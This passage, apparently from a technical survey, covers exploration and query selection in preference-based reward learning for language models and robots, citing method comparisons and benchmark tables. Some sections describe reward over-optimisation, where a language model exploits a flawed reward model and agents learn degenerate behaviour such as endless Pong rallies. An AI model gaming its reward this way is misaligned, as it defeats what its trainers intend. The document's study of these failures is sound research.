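C measures how well a single ideal mixture of answers could cover the answers of all the candidate policies. With two candidates it is at most 2, because an even mixture of them gives every answer at least half as often as either does. This bound holds however rare the better answer is in the reference, so the factor that grew exponentially in 1/β disappears. The proof assumes that the best policy is among the candidates and that the trainer finds the exact minimum. Xie and colleagues expect that minimum to become harder to find as β falls, so XPO may need fewer comparisons but a harder computation.

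Small changes to the bonus can make it useless. A more direct approach would fit the votes while also maximizing β ln Z. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under the Kullback-Leibler penalty this gives the same policies as no bonus. This happens because adding a constant to every reward raises β ln Z but changes neither the votes nor the policy. The XPO term compares the best achievable value with that of the reference's answers, so the constant cancels, and Li and colleagues count the term as genuinely optimistic.

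### When the same answer always wins

The full XPO bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Xie and colleagues call this factor an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to comparisons in which one response is strongly preferred.

Suppose a trainer wants to know whether an answer has a reward of 10 or 11, and can compare it only with an opponent whose reward is already known. The last column shows roughly how many votes the trainer would need to reach the right conclusion 95% of the time.

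| Opponent's reward | Win rate if the answer is worth 10 | Win rate if it is worth 11 | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 73% | 45 |
| 8 | 88% | 95% | 150 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 2,600 |
| 0 | 99.995% | 99.998% | 390,000 |

Good and excellent answers both beat a weak answer almost every time, so only their rare losses can distinguish them. Each extra point of reward an answer has over the weak one makes those losses about 2.7 times rarer.

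This limits the earlier remedy of taking one answer in each comparison from the reference. As the model improves, its answer is preferred in nearly all of these comparisons, so it learns little about how to improve further.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent as training goes on. It first trains a policy to beat the reference policy. The trained policy then becomes the next opponent, and training starts again. The exploration bonus also changes to favour hypotheses that predict a high win rate against the current opponent, rather than a high reward.

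If an answer much better than the opponent's exists, it would win nearly every comparison. A policy with close to that win rate must win well over half the time, so its reward must exceed the opponent's by some minimum amount. The number of opponents needed therefore grows only in proportion to the reward range. Once the model's answers lead the opponent's by no more than 1 point, a small shortfall in win rate guarantees a small shortfall in reward.

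Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the total number of comparisons that grows with the seventh power of the reward range. For a range of 10, that factor is 10 million, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁷ in the XPO bound. But doubling the range still multiplies the new bound by 128, so it gives little indication of how many comparisons a real system would need. The proof also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates.

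### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues proved that plain sampling is enough in the long run, so the practical value of an exploration bonus depends on how much it helps within a realistic number of rounds.

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, each using 20,000 prompts with one pair of answers per prompt. Another language model judged the pairs. The starting model scored 9.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that adjusts for the length of answers. After one round, XPO was slightly behind plain online DPO, but after three it scored 29.4 to online DPO's 27.3. Xie and colleagues caution that repeating a run with a different random seed can shift such scores by 3 or 4 points, which is more than XPO's 2.1-point lead.

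Three later studies repeated the comparison with similar set-ups. Chen and colleagues added SE-POPO. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) added DEPO, which gives a larger bonus to pairs of answers unlike those already compared. Li and colleagues added three bonuses of their own, and the table shows the best. The held-out tests use a reward model to measure how often the trained model beats the starting model on new prompts.

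| Study | Test | Plain DPO | XPO | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Held-out prompts | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 41.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Held-out prompts | 72.5 | 72.9 | 74.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Held-out prompts, Llama | 73.1 | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Held-out prompts, Mistral | 78.4 | 79.7 | 81.0 |

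On held-out prompts, XPO scored 0.4 points higher than plain DPO in Zhang and colleagues' test, within their reported uncertainty of about 0.6, and 0.7 points lower in one of Li and colleagues' tests. Each group's own method did best in its own study, as usually happens. Chen and colleagues tuned the bonus strength on AlpacaEval, the benchmark with the largest gains, and plain DPO has no bonus to tune.

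The AlpacaEval rows probably aren't independent either. Zhang and colleagues report scores for plain DPO, XPO and Chen and colleagues' method that are within 0.04 points of the earlier ones, much closer than scores from separate training runs would normally be.

The experiments also test less than the theory describes. Chen and colleagues took both answers from the current model in every round, so they tested their bonus without the schedule of fixed opponents. They also switched the bonus off in the third round, as did Xie and colleagues. That makes sense for a final model, since optimism helps only if later votes can correct it. But it left only two rounds in which exploration could help.

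The gains were larger on problems where good answers are hard to find. Li and colleagues collected 12,000 mathematics problems that the model, Qwen2.5-7B, had failed to solve in two attempts, and trained it on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. They measured how often it solved new problems at least once in 16 attempts. Plain DPO averaged 57% over three benchmarks, and DPO with their bonuses averaged 62–63%. On a 2025 competition exam, the success rate rose from 23% to as much as 29%. On programming problems of medium difficulty, Zhang and colleagues raised the success rate from 14.5% with plain DPO to 18.8% with DEPO, while XPO reached 15.2%. A program judged correctness in both cases, so these tests contain none of the noise in human preferences, but they support the prediction that exploration matters most when the model seldom produces the better answer.

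### Answers too alike to compare

A model can also waste votes by writing two answers that differ only in wording. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." reveals almost nothing about what people value. If the answers are "positive" and "Neutral.", people's choices show which judgement they think is right.

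One method has the model write 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks, attached to the same reward model but started from different random weights, then predict the winner of every pair of answers. The method asks for a vote on the pair they disagree about most, because a vote on a pair where they all predict the same winner would probably give them little new information.

Asghari and colleagues tested deliberate exploration on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to vote in place of people. With fewer than 20,000 votes, the Gemma model did as well as one trained offline on 200,000. They extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at a million votes, far beyond their data. The tenfold reduction also combines the effects of exploration and continuous updating, because the offline method gathered all its comparisons from the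 starting model. Their plots show that continuous updating with randomly picked pairs already gave much of the improvement over offline training.

Choosing among 16 answers helps only if the model writes the informative one. In the earlier two-option example, writing 16 answers instead of two would cut the average wait for a comparison between A and B from 11 rounds to about 2 when β is 0.1. When β is 0.02, the wait would fall from 1.6 million rounds to about 200,000, which is still far too long to be practical.

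The most uncertain comparison may be between two bad answers, so it isn't always the most useful one. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore directs comparisons at the uncertain reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Its regret bound is polynomial in all the problem's parameters.

Training tends to make a model's answers more alike. According to *DIVE* (2025), preference learning often reduces diversity, and these reductions accumulate over several rounds of training. To counter this, DIVE samples more answers per question and reuses answers from all earlier rounds. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning lowered diversity even on questions the model had not yet solved, where varied attempts were most needed.

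A model can stop learning altogether if its answers are uniform and the training signal comes from differences within a group of answers. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studies a method that scores each answer as right or wrong and compares that score with the group's average. If every answer gets the same score, the comparison gives no direction for improvement. This was true of 85% of groups at the worst point in training. With groups of eight independent answers, that figure would require a success rate of about 2% or 98%.

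These last two studies used automatic checks of correctness. The evidence that similar answers slow learning is less direct in preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured how evenly the compared pairs were spread over the possible directions of difference, with 1 being perfectly even. Plain DPO scored 0.73, XPO 0.75 and DEPO 0.81, so plain sampling kept a good deal of variety, at least over three rounds. Li and colleagues found that their bonuses made almost no difference to the variety of word sequences. With plain DPO, 84.2% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with at most 84.5% with the bonuses.

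Longer training may be riskier, especially if the reference policy changes. The guarantee that every answer keeps some minimum probability depends on the reference staying fixed. Chen and colleagues reset the reference to the current model after each round, and Asghari and colleagues used a moving average of recent models. In both cases, an answer can become rarer every round with no lower limit.

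### What a model's own answers can correct

Votes comparing a language model's current answers also reveal the reward model's mistakes, and exploration doesn't replace this advantage. The votes reveal these mistakes because training steers the language model towards answers that exploit them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents in simulated robotics and Atari games using human comparisons of their behaviour. One ablation gathered all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and the agents behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The paper also chose comparisons by disagreement among several reward models, as Asghari and colleagues later did, but on some tasks this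 did worse than choosing at random.

The sampler test by Chen and colleagues supports drawing both answers from the current model. They ran plain DPO that way, and again with one answer from the starting model. Between the second and third rounds, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 with the current model's answers, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 with the mixture. (Their table swaps the two third-round rewards, as their main results show.) Win rates against the starting model differed much less, at 91% and 89%, because both trained models already beat it in most comparisons.

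*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, states that comparisons of a model's current outputs expose ranking errors that fixed data can hide, but are still limited to what the model produces.

Repeatedly collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model and optimising the language model again reduces the exploitation of reward errors but does not end it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models for four such rounds, collecting new comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and provided a true score to compare with the estimated one. In the first round, the true score eventually collapsed below zero as the language model moved away from its starting point. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive and the gap between the two scores had narrowed,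 but some exploitation remained under every design they tried. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds, rather than only the newest, worked best. Keskin and Zeevi's agent, by contrast, escaped its trap by discarding old data. Old comparisons of language-model answers are worth keeping because they include kinds of answers the current model no longer gives.

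Wolf and colleagues also got the most reliable results by restarting the language model from its original version in every round. When they continued from the latest version instead, the language model failed to recover after exploiting the reward model a second time. They attribute this partly to its answers becoming less random. This is some of the more direct evidence that uniform answers can obstruct preference training.

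### Telling a stuck model from a mistaken one

A model that gives poor answers despite a high estimated reward may be suffering from confounding, from over-optimisation of a flawed reward model, or from a true reward that its reward model can't represent. The remedies differ, so it is worth finding out which. (The tests below are inferences from the theory and the experiments, not an established procedure.)

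Suppose the model usually gives answer A, and people prefer B to A more often than the reward model predicts. The reward model may have overrated A or underrated B. Comparing A with B can't show which, because the result depends only on the difference between their rewards. A trainer can find out by having people compare each with C, an answer whose reward is known from earlier votes.

If A does as well against C as predicted but B does better than predicted, the reward model has underrated B, an answer that the language model avoids. This is the pattern of confounding, and more comparisons between the language model's usual answers won't correct it. The trainer has to include B in the comparisons again, by taking answers from another model, adding an exploration bonus or asking about B directly.

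If A does worse against C than predicted, the reward model has overrated an answer that the language model tends to produce, which is a sign of over-optimisation. Another sign is that the estimated reward keeps rising during training while people's ratings level off or fall. New votes on current answers should help. But Wolf and colleagues found that the distributions of true and estimated scores could diverge in ways that the average scores did not show, so a trainer should check the highest-scoring answers separately.

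The trainer can test whether the reward model can represent the true reward by collecting many comparisons across all kinds of answers and refitting the model. If it can, the errors should shrink everywhere; otherwise, correcting one error tends to create another. In the earlier example, where the reward model is a straight line in answer length, balanced data would lead it to correctly rank long answers first but wrongly rank medium answers above short ones. More exploration could not correct the second ranking without undoing the first, so the trainer would need a more flexible reward model.

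## Which questions separate the reward hypotheses that matter?

During preference training, people can judge an answer only after some model has written it. An assistant that can talk to its user can also ask about actions it does not intend to take, so what it learns no longer depends on which action looks best.

In the three-option example, A wins approval 60% of the time, while one of B and C wins it 90% of the time and the other 20%. A greedy assistant that thinks B and C are equally likely to be the better one keeps choosing A. It could keep choosing A and also ask, "Would you prefer B or C?" Whether asking is better than trying B depends on how much the assistant would learn from each.

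### Measuring an answer in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If an event has probability p, its entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.47 bits for an event with a 90% chance, and 0 for a certain event. The information gain of a question or a trial is how much the agent expects it to reduce the entropy of its belief.

There is an easier way to calculate it. The total uncertainty about the true hypothesis and the answer is the same in whichever order we count them. It equals the uncertainty about the hypothesis plus what remains about the answer once the hypothesis is known, and it also equals the uncertainty about the answer plus what remains about the hypothesis once the answer is known. Rearranging these two sums gives

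information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer) under each hypothesis.

If the assistant considers the two hypotheses equally likely and tries B, its overall chance of approval is 55%, which has an entropy of 0.99 bits. The chance is 90% under hypothesis 1 (0.47 bits) and 20% under hypothesis 2 (0.72 bits), so the average entropy under the two hypotheses is 0.60 bits. The difference, about 0.40 bits, is the expected information gain about which hypothesis is true. If the assistant tries A, the chance of approval is 60% under both hypotheses, so the overall and average entropies are equal and the gain is zero.

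Suppose the user answers the question according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the approval probabilities used directly as rewards. The better of B and C has a reward 0.7 higher than the other, so the user names it 67% of the time. The assistant considers both answers equally likely, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, and 0.92 bits would remain even if it knew the true hypothesis.

| What the assistant does | Information gain |
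|---|---|
| Tries A | 0 bits |
| Tries B | 0.40 bits |
| Asks "B or C?" | 0.08 bits |
| Asks "A or B?" | 0.02 bits |

So a question isn't always better than a trial. Trying B once gives the assistant almost five times as much information as asking "B or C?", and lowers its expected reward by only 0.05. The two would be equally informative if the user named the better option about 85% of the time. Asking also makes sense when a failed trial would do serious harm.

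Even this weak answer gets a greedy assistant out of the trap. If the user says "B", the belief in hypothesis 1 rises to 0.67, which is outside the range where A looks best. The assistant then chooses B and learns the rest from the user's approvals and refusals. An unlucky sequence, such as an approval of B followed by a refusal, could return it to the trap, but it could ask again.

### A rule that can choose a pointless question

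Under volume removal, a popular rule in robotics for choosing questions, the agent asks the question expected to remove the most volume. When the user answers, the agent multiplies the probability it assigns to each reward hypothesis by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis. Before rescaling, the results add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed.

Comparing B with itself shows the flaw most clearly. Each answer has probability one half under every hypothesis, so either answer removes half of the volume. But it removes the same share from every hypothesis, so rescaling restores the original belief.

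With two options, a question's expected score is at most 0.5. "B or C?" and "B or B?" both score 0.5, and "A or B?" scores slightly less. The rule therefore ranks "B or B?", which provides no information, above "A or B?", which provides a little. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that a comparison of identical options always gets the highest possible score. They explain that volume removal has worked in practice because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stops at one whose score is good but not the highest.

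Information gain gives a comparison of identical options a score of zero, the lowest possible. It also penalises questions that are too hard to answer, because the second term of the formula subtracts the person's uncertainty about their answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that has only narrowed its passenger's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would split the range in half, but the passenger couldn't tell the difference.

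Both papers choose one question at a time because planning the best sequence is intractable. The 2019 paper claims a guarantee that this is nearly as good as planning ahead. The 2020 paper says information gain has no such guarantee, because it lacks a mathematical property that the proof needs when later questions depend on earlier answers.

They also have the agent stop asking when no question's information gain exceeds the burden it places on the user. To apply this rule, a designer has to express the user's time in bits, and the right conversion depends on how long the agent will use the answer. In the three-option example, the answer to "B or C?" raises expected reward from 0.60 to about 0.67 per round. That increase probably justifies interrupting someone who has a thousand more requests, but it may not if they have only one.

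### Information that can't change a decision

A question can reveal a lot about the reward without helping the assistant decide what to do. Suppose the law requires the assistant to end every answer with the same notice, and it doesn't know whether the notice bothers the user. If the two possibilities are equally likely and the user answers accurately, asking about the notice yields a full bit. Asking "B or C?" yields only 0.08 bits, so an assistant that maximises information about the reward would ask about the notice first. But the answer can't change what the assistant does, because A, B and C all include the notice.

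Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) designed IDRL, the method in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, to avoid questions that don't help identify the best behaviour. In their introductory example, a robot has four steps to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot can choose between them by asking about only the apple and the corn, instead of all four foods.

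IDRL finds such questions automatically. It draws several reward functions from the current belief and computes the best policy for each one. It then picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain and asks the question expected to reveal most about that difference. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits that state. If both policies visit a state equally often, its reward cancels out, so there is no need to ask about it.

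Lindner and colleagues considered asking directly which policy is best, but tracking a belief over all policies is intractable. This approach could also waste questions on choosing between two almost equally good policies.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement, giving higher ratings for faster movement towards the goal. The clips came from a noisy policy that travelled the whole corridor. After 20 ratings, the robot trained on the reward it had learned. The table shows, for two robot bodies, how much less reward the resulting policy earned than the best policy.

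| How the method chose its 20 questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, with candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries to maximise information about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, because the queries were spread along the whole corridor. IDRL first queried clips near the start, where its early policies stayed, and moved on as those policies improved. It found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall.

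To achieve this improvement, IDRL ran for about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. On a set of standard movement tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward learned this way may not work in other environments, since IDRL ignores anything that doesn't affect the choice of policy in the current one. For example, the assistant was right not to ask about the notice while the law required it, but would need the answer if the law later made the notice optional.

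### Learning the reward only as far as it matters

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer decide which differences between rewards matter. The designer supplies a measure of how well two reward functions agree, for instance in how they rank a set of behaviours. The method then picks the question whose answer is expected to update the belief so that two reward functions drawn at random from it agree most.

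In the three-option example, two hypotheses count as agreeing if they have the same best option. When the agent's belief is evenly split, two hypotheses drawn at random from it disagree half the time. The chance of disagreement falls to 25% after a trial of B and to 44% after the question "B or C?", but it stays at 50% after a question about the notice. The question about the notice would become useful if the measure also covered a future in which the notice was optional.

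This is valuable when an agent learns a reward in one setting and uses it in another. Ellis and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient and has to learn where to hold the spoon. The questions compared movements of a Sawyer arm, but the reward was for a different make, the Jaco. They used 20 possible spoon positions and ran the test 100 times, with simulated answers that matched the true reward about 95% of the time. Three versions of the method, each with its own measure of agreement, all learned rewards that suited the Jaco better than those learned using information gain, and this held on all three measures. Across all their experiments, they report improvements of up to 85%.

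The choice of measure may matter less in practice than in theory. In another test, Ellis and colleagues learned preferences about writing from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and applied them to a forum on philosophy. The version designed to predict people's answers eventually did best even on the measure that another version was designed for. They suggest this may be because the questions were chosen one at a time.

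Medicine has a similar problem, because treatments often improve one outcome but worsen another. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to compare such outcomes. The method seeks information only about the proportion of patients of each type for whom treatment is preferable, since this proportion alone determines the best treatment policy.

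### Where the questions come from

A selection rule can only choose among the questions available to it. A greedy assistant that has always chosen A has only A in its records, so it needs another source for questions that compare A with something else.

One source of questions is data recorded for another purpose. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replay pairs of recorded clips and ask which is better, so the robot doesn't have to take risks to produce a question. In one case, the recordings showed a robot moving between random points in an open area. The robot learned to circle the area anticlockwise from comparisons of short clips, although no clip contained a complete circuit.

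On many standard benchmarks, an agent trained on recorded data did about as well when the researchers replaced every reward with the same number, so they first had to find tasks on which the reward made a difference. On the five tasks they selected, they compared random questions with questions about which several reward networks disagreed. A score of 100 means the learned reward worked as well as the true one.

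| Task | Random questions | Questions chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 |

Shin and colleagues write that choosing questions by disagreement beat choosing them at random on all five tasks, but by their own figures it did worse on the merging traffic task. Each score is an average of only three runs.

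Another source is behaviour that the agent invents. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) uses a model of how the world works to generate imaginary episodes, which the user then labels. The method searches for the episode with the highest value of

usefulness as a question + λ × log(probability of the episode).

If λ is zero, the user may see incomprehensible episodes that would never happen, while a large λ gives realistic episodes that explore little. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) also creates its own questions. Its method looks for options different enough for people to choose between reliably but similar enough for the choice to be informative. One use is tuning the controller of a simulated mobile robot.

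A designer can also choose directly between reward functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is building an assistant that buys plane tickets. She adjusts its reward function until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, but nothing goes wrong in her tests because the mistake never changes which flight ranks first. Later the assistant buys her a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

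Their method would have offered Alice two simplified reward functions, one that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight. Choosing the second would show that avoiding a night flight is worth more to her than $2. Neither flight is the best available, so looking only at the best one could never have revealed this. With five reward functions, a perfectly rational designer who names the best can give only 5 different answers, while pairwise questions can establish any of 120 orderings.

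The method interprets the designer's choice by assuming that her probability of picking a reward function rises exponentially with the quality of the behaviour it produces in the training environment, where she tries it out. In simulations, asking her to choose from small sets of randomly chosen reward functions led to better behaviour in new environments, after as few as five questions, than repeatedly asking her for the best of 10,000. Choosing the sets for their information gain improved the results further.

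### Questions for larger reward models

To calculate information gain, an agent needs a range of plausible reward functions. These are easy to represent when there are only two hypotheses, or when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. A neural network may have millions of weights, so keeping a full belief over them is impractical. Researchers often train several networks instead and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, but each added network requires more computation.

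Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a single network and restrict how it can vary. They train it briefly, find the 200 directions in which its weights changed most, and then describe the network by its position along those directions. A Gaussian distribution represents the uncertainty about these 200 numbers, and an extended Kalman filter updates it after each answer. To sample a plausible reward function, the method draws 200 numbers from this distribution and converts them into a full set of weights. Each update uses only the newest answer, whereas the rival methods retrain on all the answers so far.

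Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task. It predicted preferences as well as or better than four alternatives, and trained about five times as fast as a group of five networks. However, policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method chose the questions. The main tests used small networks, with two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik write that it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of today's large language models.

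Information gain was the only selection rule they tried that at least matched random questions for all five methods. This seems to conflict with the results of Shin and colleagues, who recommend disagreement over information gain. The likely explanation is the simulated people. Shin and colleagues' always preferred the clip with the higher reward, however small the difference, so no question was too hard for them. Zhou and Biyik's followed the Bradley-Terry model and often answered close comparisons wrongly. Real people are more like the second group, which favours information gain. (This explanation is an inference from the two set-ups.)

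For language models, evidence is mixed on whether choosing questions carefully helps. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues compared active selection with random selection in online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters, with other models as judges. Active selection brought almost no improvement in win rate and made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. They suggest that a modern model's own answers are varied enough for random pairs to be informative.

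However, their result counts only against the one selection rule they tested, which picks pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. A rule that maximizes information gain would usually avoid those pairs, because if a model correctly predicts that one answer will win 99.3% of the time, a vote provides at most 0.06 bits on average. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs on which a hundred small networks disagreed, and found that deliberate selection helped.

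Active selection did have one benefit in the tests by Oh and colleagues. When they trained a small Gemma model to be harmless, random selection sometimes ruined its general abilities. With one judge, random selection lowered the model's average score on standard benchmarks by about 10 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection hardly changed it.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results, though on a simpler task. It trains a small reward model on top of a frozen language model and uses it to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Its method chose better answers than the rival selection rules, but its lead was smaller over D-optimal design, a classical statistical method that picks the comparisons expected to estimate the reward model's weights most precisely.

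### Wrong answers and wrong assumptions

All these rules rely on a model of how people answer. Suppose hypothesis 1 is true, so B is better than C, but the user favours whichever option comes first, as if it had an extra point of reward. If the assistant always asks "C or B?", the user names B only 43% of the time. After 100 answers, an assistant that doesn't know about this habit will typically give odds of over 30,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis, and asking more questions makes it more confident.

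Randomising the order would solve this problem, because the user would then name B about 64% of the time. Acting on the belief would also help. The assistant would start choosing C, which the user approves of only 20% of the time, and about eight trials would typically cancel the effect of the hundred answers. An agent can therefore ask questions to escape a trap that its actions created, and can also detect errors in the answers by acting on them. An agent that only asked questions, or that stopped updating once it was confident, could not correct errors this way.

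Some annotators also know more than others about a question's subject. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that choose both the question and the annotator whose expertise is most useful for it.

A more serious problem arises when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Mindermann and colleagues ran a test in which the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the agent assumed that each feature contributed separately. Its uncertainty became low, yet it did badly in new environments. Low uncertainty therefore shows only that the agent has chosen among its hypotheses. When the researchers let the hypotheses include combinations, the agent learned the true reward well, even though its questions still used the simpler kind of reward function. The earlier failure therefore came from the hypotheses rather than the questions. No question could reveal the value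 of a feature that never appeared in the training environment.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result in a simulated system of a person and a robot. A linear reward model kept mispredicting more than 10% of preferences, while a more flexible model continued to improve. But flexible models can disagree wildly about situations far from any data. The paper warns that choosing questions by information gain may then use them up on those situations, whether or not they matter.

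### Limited attention

People can't attend to everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a kitchen. The person carefully keeps the knife away from the stove but doesn't always keep it away from other people. A robot that takes these demonstrations at face value may conclude that distance from people hardly matters, and its first questions then go to correcting this false belief.

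Their robot uses the demonstrations to judge which features the person taught well. It keeps what it learned about those, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects have a value near zero. When it then chooses questions by information gain, it asks about the poorly taught features. The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on those. In simulation, starting from the corrected belief improved results by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the corrected belief and the explanations each helped, and using both helped more.

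The explanation adds the assumption that the person ignored everything else when answering. Suppose Merker and colleagues' robot asks about distance from people, and the path that stays farther from them also passes over the stove. If the person rejects that path because of the stove, the robot will wrongly conclude that they don't mind the knife passing close to people. Comparing two paths that differ only in their distance from people would be safer, when such a pair exists.

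### Ambiguity that no question of one kind removes

Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as a constraint that rules out some rewards. Two rewards may satisfy every constraint that one kind of question can produce. For example, error-free comparisons of outcomes do not determine whether a win is worth a gamble.

An agent can detect this situation if its hypotheses include both possibilities. Every available question will then have zero information gain about the difference between the two leading policies, even though the agent is still unsure which is better. Information gain about the reward as a whole may not reveal the problem, because some question about an irrelevant detail will usually still score above zero. The agent then needs a different kind of question, such as whether the person would take the gamble.
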